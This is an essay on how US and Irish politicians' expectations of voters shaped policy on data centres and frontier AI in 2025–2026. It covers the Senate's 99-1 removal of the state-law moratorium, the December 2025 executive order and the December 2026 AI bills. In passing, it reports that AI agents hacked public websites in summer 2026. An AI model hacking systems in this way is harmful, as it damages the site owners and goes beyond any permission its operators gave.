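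Data centres were not a main issue in Ireland's general election in November 2024, even though they used 22% of the country's metered electricity that year, about five times the American share, and Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in Europe. The election was mainly about housing and the cost of living. The small left-wing party People Before Profit had tried to ban new data centres, and its alliance fell from five seats to three.

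Ireland's larger parties had spent years courting the companies that build data centres, and none made opposition to the industry central to its campaign. In the United States, the Democrats were out of power in Washington and faced a president who had tied himself closely to the industry, so they could attack data centres, high bills and Trump in the same advertisement. European politicians who dislike the technology companies can more easily blame Americans, while calling for more data centres at home in the name of sovereignty.

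## What politicians expect of voters, and how it affects AI policy

Three days after the midterms, Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that data centre regulation wasn't among the top issues for most voters, but that tougher regulation would probably follow. This could happen if politicians restrict data centres before a rival makes an issue of them.

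This kind of influence is hard to observe. If a governor resolves a grievance before the election, the grievance changes no votes and doesn't show up in exit polls. The evidence has to come from what politicians did, and they may have acted for reasons unrelated to the next election.

### Opinions that polls don't show

In 1961 the American political scientist V. O. Key wrote about latent opinion, views that polls may miss but that are likely to emerge and matter later. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he was quite possibly right.

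Public opinion on AI risk could be latent in the same way. Hardly anyone names technology as the country's main problem, but after a serious accident people might ask who had voted against safety tests. However, nobody can measure latent opinion in advance, so a politician who expects public panic over AI and one who expects indifference can both cite it to support their view.

R. Douglas Arnold described the guesswork in more detail in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). According to graduate students' notes on the book (Wikisum's *Arnold*), members of Congress consider both the people who already care about a bill and those who might come to care. Members estimate how strongly each group would feel and how likely that feeling is to develop, then give more weight to larger groups and to their own loyal supporters.

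A dormant preference is more likely to matter if a policy's effect is large compared with what people are used to, arrives soon and happens near them, and if someone articulate is ready to complain about it. Voters also need to be able to trace the effect to a legislator's vote. Leaders who want to pass an unpopular measure try to prevent this, often by putting the measure in a very large bill.

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) distinguishes anticipatory representation from three other kinds, in which politicians keep promises from the last campaign (promissory), follow their own principles (gyroscopic) or act for people outside their district (surrogate) (summarised in *Political Representation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A vote for an AI law could be any of these. Alex Bores, who raised most of his early money outside his Manhattan district, might have been representing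 people across the country who fear advanced AI. A poll showing that voters had lost interest should change the mind of a politician anticipating the next election, but not of one acting on principle.

### One legislator's calculation

Suppose a congresswoman has to vote on a bill that requires safety tests for advanced AI models. About 300,000 people will vote in her district. If she votes no, she thinks there is a 40% chance that her next opponent will make an issue of it, in which case 1% of voters, or 3,000 people, would switch to the opponent. If she votes yes, she sees a 10% chance that an AI super PAC will attack her, and expects an attack to make 6,000 people switch. (All the numbers are invented.)

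expected loss from voting no = 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,200 votes

expected loss from voting yes = 0.1 × 6,000 = 600 votes

On average, voting yes costs her half as much. None of the 3,000 people needs to rank AI first.

But she wants to keep her seat, and the choice with the smaller average loss isn't always the safer one. Each voter who switches to her opponent cuts her lead by two votes, so her opponent's attack would cut it by 6,000 votes and the super PAC's by 12,000.

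| Her lead without any attack | Chance of losing the seat if she votes no | Chance if she votes yes | Safer vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 votes | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 8,000 votes | 0 | 10% | No |
| 20,000 votes | 0 | 0 | Either |

In a very close race, a politician should fear her opponent more than the super PAC. With a lead of 8,000 votes, she could survive her opponent's attack but not the super PAC's, so its donors have more power over her even though they are unlikely to use it. With a lead of 20,000, she can vote as she pleases, at least if nobody challenges her in a primary.

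If the vote were on a tax break for data centres, she might estimate that she had an 80% chance of being attacked for supporting it and that an attack would make 9,000 voters switch. Her expected loss would be 7,200 votes, far more than the super PAC threatens in this example.

Real legislators may not calculate this way. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 state laws with how their districts later voted on the same laws in citizen-initiated referendums. Legislators had voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with the majority's view, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts and those still allowed to run again were no more likely than others to side with their voters.

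These results cast serious doubt on the idea that fear of the next election drives policy. Matsusaka's evidence suggests that voters influence policy mainly by electing people who already agree with them. His sample excludes laws that nobody challenged, and legislators may have followed opinion more closely on those. He also doesn't deny that politicians want to be re-elected. A state legislator can safely ignore opinion if nobody notices their votes, but a governor in a televised campaign about data centres can't.

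### The Senate vote of July 2025

Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws tried three methods that Arnold describes. They argued for it on its merits, especially as a way to stay ahead of China. They put the ban in President Trump's budget bill so senators could support it without voting on it separately. When that wasn't enough, Senator Ted Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn a weaker version that would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

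Blackburn agreed and then backed out, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported. With support from the Democrat Maria Cantwell, she proposed an amendment to remove the ban. This forced senators to vote on the ban by itself, a vote that future opponents could quote in advertisements. They removed it 99 to 1, even though it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

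Fear of voters is not the only plausible reason the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws. Axios found that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that others warned about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had also opposed the ban. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Cantwell defended "good state consumer protection laws". These reasons are enough to explain the opposition, but they don't rule out an electoral motive, since politicians rarely admit to one.

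Retiring senators provide a rough test of whether fear of voters explains the result, since they no longer need anyone's vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run again. But the 99 who voted to remove it included five other senators who had announced their retirement, among them the Republican Mitch McConnell. They also included Cruz, who voted against his own ban once it was certain to lose.

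Blackburn may have had the strongest electoral motive. A month later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, whose music industry had campaigned for protection against AI imitations of singers. But she had worked on children's online safety for years and might have done the same even if she had been retiring.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, days after Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration disliked. Members of Congress did not have to vote on the order, so an opponent would find it harder to blame them for it.

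President Trump issued the order less than a year before the midterms, defying the governors and senators who had just defeated the same idea. He couldn't run again, which may have made this easier. But its details suggest that the White House knew which state laws were popular. The order asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most state rules on data centres. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had promised that preemption would not force communities to host data centres they didn't want.

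The exemptions covered subjects that voters could easily understand. They did not protect laws about the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, which few voters had heard of. Arnold's account would predict this pattern. But a federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republican senators had objected to the earlier ban partly because of child safety. The White House may have been trying to win over the senators, whatever it thought about the public.

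### Second thoughts about data centres

The clearest evidence of electoral motive comes from Republicans in the summer of 2026. In its August memo on the Ohio race, sent privately to AI companies, the party's Senate campaign committee also called data centres "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle", according to *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026). *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the committee wanted the companies to repair the industry's "toxic brand". Because the committee was asking for their help, it had some reason to make the problem sound urgent.

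Republican candidates soon began changing their message. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, described politicians in Texas, Michigan and Florida hurrying to join the backlash, less than a year after state leaders of both parties had competed for data centres with incentives. In September Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, advised Republican candidates to emphasise the conditions they would put on development, according to Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*. Candidates who followed this advice could sound tougher without opposing construction.

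Greg Abbott's growing scepticism in Texas fits this pattern, as he was a Republican facing an opponent who wanted a moratorium. But he also had practical reasons to worry about data centres' demands on the grid. Texas had suffered deadly blackouts in 2021, and in June 2025, well before the campaign, he signed a law that lets the state's grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency.

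Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania is a less obvious case. He was a strong favourite for re-election and unlikely to lose over a few thousand angry voters. He had also been fighting the regional grid operator over electricity prices since 2024. However, he was a likely presidential candidate and may have been thinking of voters in the 2028 Democratic primaries. Andrew Mamo's interpretation of the two governors, which Mills reported, therefore remains a guess.

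Refusing AI money is an easier way for a candidate to reassure voters. Candidates can turn down contributions from AI executives, but not a super PAC's independent expenditure. A candidate gives up little by making such a pledge if the industry wasn't going to support them anyway. Giving up a large sum already on offer would be better evidence of an electoral motive. Sledge found that the AI groups had mostly stayed out of contested general election races, so candidates in those races had little to refuse.

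After the election, politicians had another reason for caution. In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, Edwards (2026) repeated Newsweek's finding that the lawmakers who most favoured faster data centre construction had been the most likely to lose. Legislators may blame those defeats on data centres rather than on a terrible year for Republicans. Even if they are mistaken, their belief can change policy as much as a correct one would.

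### Congress before the vote

Congress passed no rules on advanced AI before the election, which suggests that fear of voters is not enough to produce them. Politicians had plenty of reason to act, because AI agents had hacked into public websites over the summer, and in early September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten humanity's existence.

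Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the bipartisan response in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require a "kill switch" so that a person could shut a system down. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, pushed their broader FRONTIER Act.

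These politicians were mostly reacting to events. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents in their letter, and neither was up for re-election in 2026. Solender compares the moment to earlier crises, such as the pandemic, which also made the parties more willing to cooperate. Campaigners were pressing for action too. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate signed by groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked the Senate to preserve strong state laws, citing "rising public concern".

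None of this led to a law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation and indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after election day. Trump dismissed the danger of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

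Republican strategists were telling candidates to change how they talked about data centres in the same weeks that Republican leaders felt able to go home without acting on AI risk. Perhaps the leaders thought few people would base their vote on AI risk, or perhaps they feared Trump and his supporters more than the voters who would. Johnson also controls which bills get a vote, so members who wanted a safety law could not vote for one, and members who opposed it avoided a vote that an opponent could use against them.

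### The bills of December 2026

Within five weeks of the election, members had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
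|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
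| Limits on the pace of AI development | No | No | The government could require them |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The change is clearest in FRONTIER, because the draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

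The election between the two versions is one possible reason for the change, but there are others. Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally on the new bill, although Trahan, a Democrat, says they are still talking. Without a Republican partner to keep, she no longer has to offer preemption. The summer's incidents, the employees' warnings and the campaigners' letter, which asked for the same concession, also came between June and December.

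The sponsors' own electoral positions don't strongly suggest fear of voters either. Schiff won a six-year term in 2024 and won't face voters until 2030, and Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs hold safe Democratic seats. If the election influenced these bills, it may have done so as Matsusaka describes, by giving more power to people who already wanted them. Democrats were about to control both chambers, so a strict proposal had become worth drafting.

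Two members of Congress gave better evidence of electoral thinking in what they wrote for a series about the 2028 election, which Hashim and colleagues summarise. Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until then to deliver the protections voters were asking for. Both explicitly anticipated voters' reactions, but both had supported AI rules before the midterms, so they may have been using the next election to persuade colleagues of something they already believed.

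The proposals are also partly statements of intent. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take another 18 months to come into force. A sponsor who wants a record to run on in 2028 benefits from publishing a bill even if it never becomes law.

### How well politicians know their voters

All of this depends on what politicians think voters want, and politicians are often wrong about that. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) uses 3,765 survey responses from American politicians, collected in 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated what share of people in their districts held various views, and the study compared their answers with estimates from large public surveys.

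Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, by over 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. Republicans made the larger errors. Even in districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that voters opposed it by three to one.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were generalising from the people who contacted them. In 2008 Republican voters were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House, and they were especially likely to contact Republican members. If Broockman and Skovron are right, the direction of the error depends on who is writing letters and attending meetings at the time, and they accept that a wave of protest could reverse it.

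Later work suggests other sources of error. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describes research in which elites tended to assume that the public shared their views, whatever those were. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* reports an attempt to correct this by encouraging officials not to project their opinions onto voters. The officials became less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but no better at identifying what the majority thought.

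AI was not among the issues Broockman and Skovron studied, and these mechanisms could lead politicians to misjudge opinion in either direction. Opponents of data centres fill township meetings while people who don't mind them stay at home, so a local politician could easily overestimate the opposition. A governor who is excited about AI investment could underestimate the opposition by assuming that everyone else is excited too. On AI risk, a member of Congress hears from industry lobbyists and safety campaigners, who are both poor guides to what a typical voter thinks.

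After so many polls and local votes, nearly all politicians must have known by late 2026 whether people liked data centres. They could still misjudge how many people would change their vote over one, because even pollsters can't measure this well.

If politicians overestimate how many votes an issue will change, they will pass rules that voters wouldn't have punished them for rejecting. Suppose only 600 voters would switch, not the 3,000 the congresswoman estimated. Voting against safety tests would then reduce her lead of 4,000 by only 1,200, so she could safely vote no. She might never discover her mistake, because after voting yes she wouldn't see how many votes she would have lost by voting no. Politicians who overestimate an issue's effect on votes may also increase that effect by campaigning on it, since loyal supporters tend to adopt their party's position.

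Politicians who underestimate voters' concern leave an opening for a challenger. That may have happened in Texas, where Abbott spent years courting data centres before becoming more sceptical. But such mistakes can be easier to correct. Field experiments that Broockman and Skovron cite found that a single poll of the district, or a few dozen calls from constituents, could change how legislators voted. An organised group of residents can make that many calls even if most of their neighbours are indifferent.

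### Data centres or AI risk?

Arnold's four conditions help explain why politicians who fear voters have done more about data centres than about the danger of advanced AI.

| Condition | Data centres | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect compared with what people are used to | A sharp rise in a familiar bill | Possibly enormous, but with no earlier loss to compare it to |
| Arrives soon | Next month's electricity bill | Nobody knows when |
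| Happens nearby | A site at the edge of town | No particular place |
| Someone ready to complain | Residents' groups and opposing candidates | AI company employees and safety groups |

Employees who warn about their own companies are unusually credible, so AI risk does well on the last condition. It does badly on the others, and harm from AI is also harder to trace to individual politicians. A voter can find out who approved a data centre, but if a company releases a dangerous model, hundreds of members of Congress share the blame for not having passed a law.

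It's also easier for politicians to act on data centres than on AI models. States can restrict data centre construction without federal approval. The midterms gave Democrats full control of the state governments in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, the Associated Press reported. A federal law on AI models needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats expect to have about 54, and then Trump's signature. States can pass their own laws on models, as California and New York have, but a company that dislikes them can lobby Congress to override them.

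Rules on AI risk were nevertheless advancing by December. The White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The year's security incidents are a likelier cause of these advances than fear of voters, since Trump can't run again and called the danger a hoax seven weeks before the midterms.

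Fear of voters could still influence politicians on AI risk, as it influenced Kennedy. Supporting safety tests carries little political risk and protects them from having to explain a no vote after a disaster. But a weak law would protect them nearly as well as a strong one, because few voters could tell the difference between a duty to publish a safety plan and a power to stop the release of a dangerous model.
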